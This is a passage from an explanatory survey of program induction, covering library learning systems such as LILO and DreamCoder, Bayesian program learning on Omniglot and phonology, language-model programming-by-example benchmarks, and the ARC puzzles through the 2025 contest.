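*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help search for programs. It gets a description of each task in words as well as examples, which is more help than program induction normally allows. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) had already used descriptions during training. In each round of *LILO*, OpenAI's Codex model proposes programs, an ordinary guided search also tries the tasks, and Stitch compresses the solutions. A language model then gives each new function a name and a short explanation. For example, Stitch found the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" in several solutions, and the model named it `vowel_regex`.

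The table shows the average share of test tasks solved over three runs, on harder versions of DreamCoder's domains:

| System | Editing text | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with descriptions | 44% | 95% | 29% |
| Language model alone | 76% | 89% | 32% |
| Language model and search, no library | 77% | 96% | 38% |
| Language model and library, functions without names | 53% | 86% | 21% |
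| Language model and library, functions with names | 63% | 88% | 21% |
| LILO: language model, named library and search | 77% | 97% | 49% |

A library did not help the language model when it worked without the search. Library functions with names like `fn_42` made it much worse at editing text, and good names recovered less than half of the loss. The full system clearly beat the model with search but no library only on drawing, and its results there varied too much between runs for three runs to be conclusive.

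The library did help the search. Grand and colleagues froze LILO's final library and searched without any descriptions, which solved 64 per cent of the text tasks and 41 per cent of the drawings. The same search solved 22 and 1 per cent with the starting language, and 42 and 31 per cent with DreamCoder's libraries. A language model has already learned what a vowel is, whereas a search has to find the right five letters among 26⁵ combinations, so the library gave the search access to what the model had learned. Codex is now several generations old, and stronger models may make better use of unfamiliar functions.

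### Why the domains stayed small

A library learner can compress only solutions it has already found, so it must be able to solve some problems with its starting language. DreamCoder's starting language was enough to solve 3.7 per cent of the problems in the text competition, and LILO's was enough to solve 1 per cent of the drawings. Researchers therefore have to include some tasks that are easy to solve with the starting operations they choose. LILO's runs also began with a small set of simple solved examples. According to Grand and colleagues, DreamCoder needed more than two months of processor time for a single domain, much of it to discover basic functions that any programmer knows.

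The researchers also chose what DreamCoder's programs could manipulate. They gave it pen movements for drawing, hand movements for building towers, and a network designed for images when the tasks were images. DreamCoder learned each domain separately, and Ellis and colleagues leave open whether it could learn many at once from a single small language. They doubt that starting from so little is the best approach, since 20 exercises took a year of processor time, and suggest a richer starting point, such as the standard libraries of programming languages. A language model that writes Python starts with such libraries.

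Compressing solutions can also miss useful functions, because the first solution found for a task may not be the one that would reveal them. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) therefore studies whether there is a language in which every task has some solution, instead of starting from particular solutions. It proves that an algorithm can always answer certain versions of this question.

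### Compressing the past or the future

DreamCoder scores a function by how much it shortens the solutions found so far. This works if future tasks resemble past ones, as they do when researchers draw both from the same collection. People usually meet tasks in a sequence that changes over time, and seldom see the same one twice. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) points out that people can't keep re-solving all their old tasks to compare libraries, the way most of these systems do.

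*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose which patterns to save for reuse. Sixty people recruited online rebuilt patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few basic shapes, using seven operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it in later tasks.

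Half of the participants rebuilt 14 patterns, each an extension of an earlier one, so saving past solutions was a good strategy. The other half rebuilt 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in a group shared a hidden part, but by design no pattern was a shortcut to another. An algorithm that compresses past solutions scores a helper by its size times the number of those solutions that contain it. After the first pattern of a group, the whole pattern therefore scores higher than the smaller hidden part, although only the hidden part will be useful again.

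Nearly everyone saved helpers. Participants completed 92 per cent of the patterns in the first experiment and 82 per cent in the second. They took about four steps per pattern, while programs made only of the basic shapes needed about nine. The researchers measured how much the most popular helpers would shorten the solutions to the whole sequence, including patterns participants had not yet seen. In the first experiment, people and the past-compressing algorithm both came close to the best possible helpers. In the second, people still came close, but the algorithm did worse, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which wrote Python functions at a low setting for reasoning effort.

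This is good evidence that people do more than compress their past solutions. The measure pools 30 people and counts the helpers they saved most often, which averages out individual mistakes, so it is weaker evidence of how well one person chooses. Hernandez Cano and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations, but they did not build a system that predicts future tasks, and how people anticipate what they will need is still unknown.

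They also prove that choosing a single helper function to compress a set of programs as much as possible is NP-complete, even if each program is a flat sequence of symbols. Like the hardness theorems about finding programs, this result concerns the worst case. On realistic collections, Stitch finds the best helper in milliseconds to minutes.

### Programs behind pictures

A system that explains raw data has to find the inputs as well as the program. Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum tried this on 23 visual concepts from a test designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In one concept, every image shows two shapes that touch. Their system converts each image into a list of shapes with positions and sizes, and notes which shapes touch or contain others. A constraint solver then looks for a short drawing program that can produce all the examples from different inputs. Each time it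 finds one, it looks for a shorter one, until none exists.

To classify a new image, the system adds it to the examples of each class in turn and checks which class's description grows less. With three examples of each class, it was more accurate on average than a neural network trained on 2,000 examples or an older method that used 10,000. It also reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on more of the problems. People had needed about six examples and solved 20 of the 23 problems on average.

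The researchers supplied much of the solution by writing the program that divides images into shapes and a drawing language with commands for moving, turning and resizing. The language could not rotate a shape, so it couldn't express some of the concepts. They did not expect a fully general method to become practical in the foreseeable future. Ellis, Ritchie and colleagues later trained a neural network to find the lines and shapes in a hand drawing, and then searched for a program that draws them (*Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images*, 2017).

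### Handwritten characters

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the approach to handwriting in 2015. Their Omniglot data set has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a person or machine sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet.

Bayesian program learning represents a character as a small program that draws it. Simple pen movements form strokes, and the program specifies how the strokes connect. Running the program again gives a slightly different drawing, as when a person writes the same letter twice. The system infers from a single image which programs could have produced it. It has already learned which strokes and connections are common by training on images and pen recordings of other alphabets.

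Three years later, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed the progress of neural networks on the same test. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, then improved on it with a network that compares two images part by part. The table gives the share of wrong answers after training on 30 alphabets, and on five, which is closer to what a person has seen:

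| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | not applicable |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple neural network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network, tested in 2019 | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same, with rotated characters as extra training data | 1.75% | 4.9% |
| The same, with rotated characters and one-to-one matching | 0.5% | 1.5% |

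With 30 alphabets, neural networks have therefore overtaken both people and the program learner. Without the rotated characters, one-to-one matching gave Polis and Ilin's network a perfect score. But the matching relies on knowing that the 20 test images all show different characters, and people who classified one image at a time did not have that information. With only five alphabets, the network needed the extra training data to come close to the program learner, and both the extra data and the matching to beat it.

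Classification was one of five tasks Lake and colleagues set. Their system could also draw new examples of a character, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, the judges were right 49 per cent of the time. They were right 59 per cent of the time when they compared the order and direction in which people and the system drew the strokes. Polis and Ilin's network can only compare images. In 2019 Lake and colleagues complained that no new system had attempted all five tasks.

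Other systems have since attempted the drawing tasks. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) puts neural networks inside a program that draws a character part by part. In *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022) built a model that learned strokes from images alone, without the pen recordings, and matched the best existing results on some of the tasks. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reports that a system with no training on other alphabets produced drawings that judges could hardly distinguish from people's, though its classification was "good (albeit not excellent)".

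The program learner is efficient partly because its designers built in what they knew about handwriting. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* points out that it starts with simple strokes as symbols and combines them into characters. It doesn't have to learn that a pen makes strokes or that characters consist of them. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are controversial, but reply that people don't learn characters from scratch either.

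### Rules of word formation

The verb example at the start of this section is a simplified version of another experiment by Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum. Their system received five forms of each verb, spelled as sounds, and had to find the stems, the rules and the irregular verbs together. It consistently recovered the regular rules of English from samples of seven verbs.

*Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) extended this to 70 problems from linguistics textbooks, covering 58 languages. In Serbo-Croatian, for example, the feminine form of an adjective adds an "a" to the masculine. But the word for "clear" is "yasan" in the masculine and "yasna" in the feminine. The shortest explanation is that the stem is "yasn" and the language inserts an "a" between two consonants at the end of a word. A learner that sees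 only finished words has to infer both the stem and the rule.

The system gives these problems to Sketch, the constraint solver that fills holes in programs. Solving a whole problem at once is usually too hard, so the system starts with a small set of rules, finds words those rules get wrong, and looks for the smallest change that fixes them. It found every correct stem, prefix and suffix in 60 per cent of the problems, and most of them in 79 per cent. The team graded a random sample of 15 problems, with help from a linguist on the team, and found that when the stems were correct, the rules usually were too.

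A solution took 3.6 hours on average. SyPhon, an earlier system that linguists can use interactively, takes seconds or minutes but failed on 76 per cent of the problems. It is faster because it assumes that stems and rules are largely independent and does not allow rules that act at a distance.

Here too, the researchers supplied a great deal, including the general form of a sound rule and the features that linguists use to describe sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Without those features and the ability to express long-range rules, the system solved only the simplest problems. The researchers also gave it the grammatical form of each word and specified which words shared a stem. The textbook problems have at most a few hundred words, chosen to illustrate particular rules. In a Polish problem, all the stem vowels happened to be "o" or "u", and the system found an alternative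 set of rules that relied on this coincidence.

The team also had the system learn from one language how to approach another. It solved 30 of the problems and extracted 21 templates for rules that recurred across languages. One template was vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word have to match. The system then tried again with the templates as a prior, and on the hardest problems it explained 31 per cent more of the data on average. This form of library learning from raw data helped because the languages share patterns.

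*One model for the learning of language* starts with much less linguistic knowledge. Its system is given only general operations and a set of strings, without meanings or grammatical labels, and builds a program that generates the strings. It learned grammars of several levels of complexity from little data, with no examples marked as wrong. Gold's theorem does not rule this out, because it relies on a teacher who chooses the strings to mislead the learner. If the strings are a random sample, a grammar that allows many strings that never appear becomes less probable with each new string.

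## Language models asked to infer programs from examples alone

DreamCoder had to discover functions such as filtering and sorting, which a language model trained on code has already learned. The language model also doesn't need a small language designed for the task, because its training has made some Python programs far more probable than others.

### A prior learned from human code

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Multiplying the probabilities of a program's tokens gives the probability of the whole program. If the user's examples come before the program in the text, those probabilities depend on the examples. A system can then sample programs and test them, as Chan and Cotterell's does.

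Such a prior can make a program much shorter in effect. The factorisation program printed in the first section has about 170 characters, or 1,360 bits as plain text. If a model splits it into 60 tokens and gives each a probability of about 0.8, the whole program has a probability of about one in 650,000, which corresponds to 19 bits. These figures are illustrative, and other ways of writing the same function add to its total probability. Researchers used to get savings like this by designing a language in which the wanted programs were short.

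*Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) gives examples of what general-purpose code adds. One task is to number the lines of a poem, which requires counting as well as editing text. Another is to turn "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California". The right program for this is a lookup table, and the model fills in the states that the user never mentioned.

A language model's prior over programs reflects the programs people publish, which may differ from the program a particular user wants. Chan and Cotterell warn that the prior may also be calibrated differently for programs people find plausible than for benchmark functions. Most studies of program synthesis with language models have given the model more help than examples alone. According to *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), they usually describe the task in words and seldom specify it by examples.

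### Fine-tuning in 2024

Language models with only general training did badly when Li and Ellis gave them examples without a description of the task. Li and Ellis therefore further trained DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for code, to write a program when given its inputs and outputs. To make the training data, they started from small sets of solved problems: 50 about lists, 40 about text and 200 drawings. A language model wrote many variations on these programs, along with inputs for them, and Li and Ellis ran the programs to get the outputs. DeepCoder's training data came from a similar process, but its programs were systematic combinations of functions, whereas Li and Ellis's imitated programs that people had chosen.

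On a hard collection of Microsoft's text-editing tasks, the largest fine-tuned model got every held-out output right for 82 per cent of the problems, compared with 33 per cent for Excel's Flash Fill. The model also solved 90 per cent of the test drawing tasks, more than DreamCoder. It almost never wrote a correct program at the first attempt and needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem on one graphics processor. A search without a good prior would have to try vastly more programs.

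Accuracy fell when the test tasks differed from the training tasks. A smaller version scored 76 per cent on the hard text tasks after training on others from the same collection, but 59 per cent after training on an easier collection. Li and Ellis then let the model attempt new tasks, added its successful programs to the starting set and trained it again, much as DreamCoder learns from its own solutions. This raised scores by about ten percentage points in each domain and almost tripled the number of long drawing programs the model could find. It still failed on drawings unlike any it had already solved.

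### Letting the model test its guess

*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) notes that most work on learning programs from examples assumes that the examples determine a single program. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how often that assumption fails. They gave each model ten examples of a hidden Python function and let it query the function on 20 more inputs. The model could also submit a program, up to twice, to a testing tool that searched for an input on which the program and the hidden function gave different outputs. If the tool found one, the model received it and could revise its program.

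The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 53 per cent of the functions. Its first program reproduced all ten examples in 68 per cent of cases, but only 39 per cent passed the testing tool. More than four in ten of the programs that fitted the examples were therefore wrong. Extra examples helped a little: o3-mini solved 51 per cent of the functions when it could see only ten examples, and 56 per cent when it could see 30. (These last figures also include a version of the test that reveals the functions' names.)

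The test requires a program to match the hidden function even when that function crashes. In one case, the hidden function checked whether a list contained any duplicates, and the model wrote a program that compared the elements in pairs. The testing tool then found an input whose elements Python cannot put in a set. The hidden function crashed on this input and the model's program did not. The model had to rewrite its program to crash as well, although the first version would have satisfied anyone who wanted to check for duplicates.

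### Eight examples and no description

In 2026, Dong and colleagues built IO2CodeBench, a benchmark that gives a model eight examples of each task and no description. Its 125 tasks come in four levels. The base level has 62 short tasks, such as reversing a list or keeping a running sum, and the algorithm level has 35 that need several steps. Another 18 involve geometry. In the remaining ten, the input is a picture and the output is a number, such as how many discs the picture shows.

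A program solves a task only if it gets all 15 held-out cases right. For the picture tasks, the score is instead the average share of held-out cases that are right. The table shows the results, in per cent, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the language model:

| Method | Base | Algorithm | Geometry | Pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical programming by example | 21 | 20 | 0 | 17 | 15 |
| Asking the model directly | 35 | 49 | 33 | 11 | 32 |
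| Model writes code test by test | 21 | 49 | 61 | 19 | 38 |
| Programming by example with a model and execution results | 52 | 60 | 22 | 21 | 39 |
| FunSearch | 47 | 66 | 39 | 29 | 45 |
| AlphaEvolve | 52 | 60 | 56 | 22 | 47 |
| CodeEvolve | 61 | 60 | 44 | 33 | 50 |
| DIO-Agent (Dong and colleagues' own) | 61 | 71 | 61 | 41 | 59 |

The last column averages the four levels equally, so the ten picture tasks count as much as the 62 base tasks. On the other 115 tasks, DIO-Agent solved 74, CodeEvolve 67, AlphaEvolve 63 and direct prompting 45. Classical programming by example solved 20, which is unsurprising because such methods depend on a language fitted to one domain, and these tasks come from many.

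Changing the language model made less difference than changing the method:

| Language model | Asking directly | AlphaEvolve | DIO-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31% | 47% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 47% | 57% |

Dong and colleagues report an average of 44 per cent, excluding the picture tasks, for asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly. All three models were weaker than the best of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

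A model may also improve simply by trying more often, so Dong and colleagues compared their agent's 40 rounds with 40 independent attempts by the same model. The best of the independent attempts solved 40 per cent on average, and the agent solved 64 per cent. The agent's average varies between 59 and 65 per cent across the paper, partly because the settings differ, so small gaps between methods mean little. The 24-point gap is much larger than this variation.

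Most of the agent's failures were programs that had memorised the examples. In an analysis of 115 runs, 42 ended in a program that failed the held-out tests, and 36 of those programs had reproduced all the visible examples. They averaged 834 characters, while the successful programs averaged 250. Programs that kept growing as the agent saw more examples were correct in 9 of 34 runs, while those that kept shrinking were correct in 17 of 18. Under the theory of description length, a long program that fits only a few examples is suspect, and a user could have spotted most of these without any held-out tests.

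### The simplest change first

DIO-Agent tries to prevent memorisation with a rule from test-driven development, in which programmers write a test, make the program pass it and then write the next test. The software engineer Robert C. Martin proposed that at each step they should prefer the simplest kind of change that works. He ranked the changes roughly as follows, starting with the simplest: return a constant, use a variable, add a statement, add a condition, use a list, turn a condition into a loop, and call a function. Dong and colleagues put this ranking in the language model's instructions and forbade the model to match whole inputs or build lookup tables.

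The prime-factor task shows how this works. The agent has the factors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 30, where 1 has none:

| Program | Examples reproduced |
|---|---|
| Return an empty list | 1 of 8 |
| Return a list containing n | 2 of 8 |
| If n is even, divide out one 2, then append what remains if it is more than 1 | 5 of 8 |
| Divide out every 2, then append what remains if it is more than 1 | 7 of 8 |
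| Divide out every 2, then every 3, and so on | 8 of 8 |

The constant fails on 2, and the variable fails on 4 because its answer has two parts. Adding a condition handles 4 and 6 but gives [2, 4] for 8, which suggests repeating the division. Dong and colleagues then go straight to the last program, but changing "if" to "while" produces only the fourth. That is the plausible competing program from the first section, so the agent still needs someone to supply an example like 30 to rule it out.

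The agent also sorts the examples from simple to complex and reveals them in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's best program. After each attempt, the model sees a few of the failed cases and any error messages. The average score fell from 59 to 51 per cent without the staged examples, to 54 without the ranking of changes, and to 55 without the failed cases.

### When a score replaces the examples

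The rest of DIO-Agent is an evolutionary search, like genetic programming, with a language model in place of random mutation. A random change usually breaks a program, while a model tends to propose changes that a programmer might make. Dong and colleagues credit FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system published in 2024, with first showing that such a search could discover new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, extended the method to many other problems. The loop is the same in each case:

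1. Start with a simple program and give it a score by running it.
2. Show the model one or more of the best programs so far and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new program, score it, and keep it if it does well.
4. Repeat, often with several separate pools of programs that occasionally exchange members, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.

The search can only be as good as the function that scores its answers. Suppose the problem is to place as many points as possible on a 10-by-10 grid so that no three lie on a straight line. A few lines of code can score any arrangement by counting its points, or giving zero if it breaks the rule. The person who writes this code doesn't need to know any good arrangements. An arrangement of 17 points scores higher than one of 16, so the score can guide the search towards better answers. A program that only prints a memorised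 legal arrangement of 20 points has solved the problem, because 20 is the maximum when each of the ten rows can hold at most two.

Eight examples make a much poorer specification because they check a program on only eight inputs. The score can take just nine values, and a lookup table of the examples gets the highest. The search then maximises something other than what the user wants. DIO-Agent tries to correct this by subtracting small penalties from the score for complexity and for copying the examples. Its programs copied 14 per cent of the example cases, compared with 27 per cent for AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve also stopped early without a solution on 17 per cent of the tasks, compared with under 4 per cent for DIO-Agent.

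AlphaEvolve scored 47 per cent on IO2CodeBench, but it wasn't designed for this kind of task. A system's success on problems where solutions can be scored reliably is weak evidence that it can infer a rule from a few cases.

### Complete specifications and dedicated solvers

Unlike a score, a formal specification determines whether a program is right on every input. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) used such specifications to compare language models with the best dedicated solver for each of four kinds of task. GPT-5 got one attempt per task. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could keep trying for up to 10 minutes on most tasks and 15 on the recursive functions, but it got no information about why earlier attempts had failed.

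| Task | Number | Dedicated solver | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that must obey rules about the order of events | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of protocols for networked computers | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 was ahead on syntax-guided synthesis, about level on two other kinds of task and far behind on controllers. Its failures with controllers were often unrelated to logic. Of the 204 it missed, 72 hit the output limit, 51 had syntax errors, 41 took too long to check and 40 were shown to be wrong. It solved only 150 when it had to write the same controllers in a less readable format. For the protocols, Egolf and colleagues normally required programs to follow a prescribed grammar. Without that requirement GPT-5 solved 149 instead of 136, so the small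 language that helps a search hindered the model here.

A learned prior can lead a model to repeat the same wrong answers. On the recursive functions, only 165 of Qwen2.5-Coder's 1,159 answers were distinct, and in one task it gave the same two wrong programs 516 times. An enumerating search never tries the same program twice, but a model that puts most of its probability on a few wrong answers can use all its attempts on them. Chan and Cotterell's models, which were too confident in their first guesses, had the same problem.

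GPT-5 is also out of date, and Egolf and colleagues tested neither model with feedback from the checker. Their results still help show why program induction is hard. Where a checker can reject every wrong program, a model from 2025 was often as good as a specialised solver. Given only a few examples, the same model would also have to guess which of the programs that fit them was intended.

### The strongest models, on circuits

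*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. It adapts to hardware the task in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), where a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run. In the hardware version, an agent sends signals to a simulated circuit, observes the outputs and designs a replacement from standard logic gates. The agent has six hours, and hidden tests compare the two circuits at every clock tick.

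The 18 circuits include processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. In one setting, the agent knows which pins are the clock and reset, but the other pins have anonymous names such as "input 3". In the other setting, it also gets a short description of what the circuit is for and what each pin does. Half of the score depends on correct behaviour. The other half depends on speed, size and power use, and counts only if the replacement passes every test. A replacement that matches the original on everything scores 1, and an unusually efficient one can score more.

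| Agent's model | Average score, pins unnamed | Average score, purpose described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Best of four other models | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The description made little difference. Across all six models, 15.7 per cent of attempts passed every test in each setting. This is partly because an agent that knows it is dealing with an image decoder must still find out what the decoder does when a reset interrupts it. The agents also chose their own experiments, which gave them far more information than eight fixed examples. Most program induction tasks are much smaller than a processor, so a model that scores near 0.5 here could score much higher on short Python functions.

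A written description of the task matters more when the task is a database query. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs in Datalog, a logic language for such queries, from requests in ordinary language. Six models got 53 to 55 per cent right on average without an example, and about six percentage points more with one. Claude Opus 5 did best, getting 76 per cent right when given one example. Older synthesizers that had only examples reached at most 36 per cent, even though the test conditions favoured them.

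### Recall or inference

A model that returns a correct factorisation program may have inferred the rule from the examples, or recognised the numbers as prime factors and reproduced a program from its training data. Wei and colleagues argue that leaving out the description prevents models from retrieving a memorised solution, but a list such as [2, 2, 3] next to 12 can be as good a cue as the word "factorise". All the functions in CodeARC come from published collections of programming problems, so the solutions may well be in the models' training data.

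Wei and colleagues tested the effect of one cue by running the benchmark with and without the functions' names:

| Model | Solved with names | Solved without names | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 11.0% | 4.8% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 29.2% | 15.8% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% | 13% |
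| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% | 11% |

The small models relied heavily on names such as `is_palindrome`, while the strongest ones scored almost as well without them. Wei and colleagues conclude that strong inductive reasoning is the main reason for high scores. But the strongest models may instead have recognised familiar functions in the examples, and this result can't rule that out.

Li and Ellis tried to rule out a cruder form of recall, in which their fine-tuned model ignores the examples and writes whatever programs are common. If it did that, the programs it found quickly would be those with a high probability before it saw any examples. That probability predicted its success poorly, as did program length. The best predictor was the program's probability after the model had read the examples, so the examples clearly influenced what it wrote. A model that used the examples to pick out a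 remembered function would give the same result.

One circuit in ChiProgramBench almost certainly requires recall. It implements Camellia, a published cipher that no agent could feasibly infer from inputs and outputs alone. Gou and colleagues removed the software versions of the cipher from the agents' computers, but Claude Opus 5.5 still averaged 0.94 on this circuit with the pins unnamed. Presumably it recognised the cipher from the sizes of its inputs and outputs, remembered the algorithm and checked its guess by experiment. This is a legitimate way to identify a program, and engineers examine unfamiliar devices the same way, but it doesn't work for a rule that nobody has published.

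IO2CodeBench offers some evidence that language models do worse on less familiar rules. When asked directly, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 49 per cent on the algorithm level and 35 per cent on the supposedly easier base level. The algorithm level includes many textbook exercises, and the model got Fibonacci numbers, Roman numerals and greatest common divisors entirely right, although it failed on factorials. The base level has more rules that few people would have reason to write down, such as a running sum that resets at a certain number.

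The clearest contrast is in addition, which follows the same procedure in every number base but which programmers write far more often for binary. DIO-Agent's programs got 73 per cent of the held-out cases right in binary, 20 per cent in base 3 and none in base 7, although all three had reproduced the eight visible examples. Larger bases may also be harder because they have more pairs of digits, 49 in base 7 against four in binary, and eight examples may not include them all. But a program that had captured the rule for carrying would also work on pairs missing from the examples.

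## The ARC puzzles as a test case, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test solvers on unpublished rules, so that they could not rely on recall. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns, regardless of what it already knows. *PotARCin* (2026) summarises his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience. In ARC, the skill is applying a task's rule, and the experience is the input-output pairs that illustrate it. Each task has its own rule and the organisers keep some tasks secret, so remembered solutions should be of little use. The rules rely on ideas that people acquire early in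 life, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In one task from the original set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, the input contains a small framed picture with some isolated coloured cells scattered around it. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes the rule as returning the picture, rotated or reflected in whichever of eight ways matches the isolated cells. A solver has two attempts at each test input, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right. The solver submits only a grid, so systems that write programs and systems that predict the output directly can compete on the same tasks.

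### A small puzzle as a program

This puzzle is much smaller than the real ones. Zero stands for black, and the other digits stand for colours.

```
Example 1             Example 2
0 3 0     0 0 0       4 0 0     0 0 0
0 0 0 ->  0 0 0       7 0 2 ->  4 0 0
5 0 0     5 3 0       0 0 0     7 0 2
```

Coloured cells seem to fall to the bottom of their columns. In Python:

```
def solve(grid):
    columns = []
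    for col in zip(*grid):
        cells = [c for c in col if c != 0]
        columns.append([0] * (len(col) - len(cells)) + cells)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

The program takes each column, collects its coloured cells in order and puts the black cells above them. It reproduces both examples. With only one example, some other rules would also fit. "Paint the bottom row with the lowest colour in each column" fits the first example but loses the 4 in the second. "Slide the whole picture down until it touches the bottom" fits the second, but in the first the 5 already touches the bottom, so the 3 would not move.

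A third rival fits both examples. Perhaps whole shapes fall, and keep their form as they do. The two rules disagree on this test input:

```
0 0 0
6 6 0
0 1 0
```

If cells fall separately, the left 6 drops to the bottom row. If shapes fall whole, the bar of 6s rests on the 1 and nothing moves. A solver could use its two attempts to submit both answers. The designer of a real task is supposed to include enough example pairs to leave a single correct answer.

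### Which tasks a score refers to

ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025, has 1,000 training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public set, so developers can study it while they build a solver, and a language model may have been trained on it. The semi-private set is hidden, but the organisers use it to test companies' models and for the running leaderboard of their annual contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. They use the private set only for the contest's final ranking. Kaggle calls the running leaderboard the "public leaderboard", but its scores come from the semi-private set, not the public set.

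Solvers in the contest run without internet access. They have twelve hours on four modest graphics processors (Nvidia L4s) to attempt all 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task.

A human baseline of "100 per cent" on the ARC puzzles means that at least one person solved each task, and different people may have solved different tasks. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that individuals average 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. According to an online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 76 per cent comes from the easier training tasks, which 1,729 paid volunteers attempted. They averaged 64 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set.

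### From hand-made languages to direct prediction

The first large ARC competition took place on Kaggle in 2020. The best entries searched for programs in hand-made languages of grid operations, and scores then rose only gradually for several years, as *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), puts the 2020 winner, known as Icecuber, beside later systems. All the scores are from semi-private sets, as of 14 May 2025:

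| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, 2020 | search in a hand-made language | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects, 2024 | direct prediction by a language model | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, medium effort | long reasoning, then an answer | 53.0% | 3.0% |

The report treats anything under 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. Six years of progress on the first version had therefore led to almost none on the second. According to the survey, the difficulty comes from rules that combine more than two or three steps, because each extra step multiplies the number of candidate programs.

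In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether a solver should write a program. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a neural network to write Python programs and another to output the answer grid directly, using the same puzzles for both. The two copies solved different test puzzles. The program writer did better when a rule required exact calculation or combined several ideas, and the direct predictor did better when a rule depended on fuzzy perception. Since the architecture and training puzzles were the same, the difference must come from whether the network output a program or a grid.

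Some ARC puzzles are easier to express as programs than others. "Draw one square for every red cell" takes a line or two of code that works as reliably for 17 cells as for three, while a network that fills in the grid cell by cell can miscount. People can easily see how to "repair the damaged part of the pattern", but a program for it must define what counts as a pattern and what counts as damage.

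The ARChitects, who won first prize in that year's contest, relied on direct prediction. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes their method. The team trained a language model to write grids as text, then trained it again on the example pairs of each test task. They sampled several candidate answers and kept those to which the model still assigned high probability when the whole puzzle was rotated or reflected. This check partly makes up for the lack of a program to run, because a correct answer should remain correct under those changes. The system scored 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's private set, slightly less than on the semi-private one.

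The NVARC team won the 2025 contest with the same design, using a model of at most four billion parameters trained on 3.26 million samples. It scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's report, gives a cost of $0.20 per task.

### Run, compare, revise

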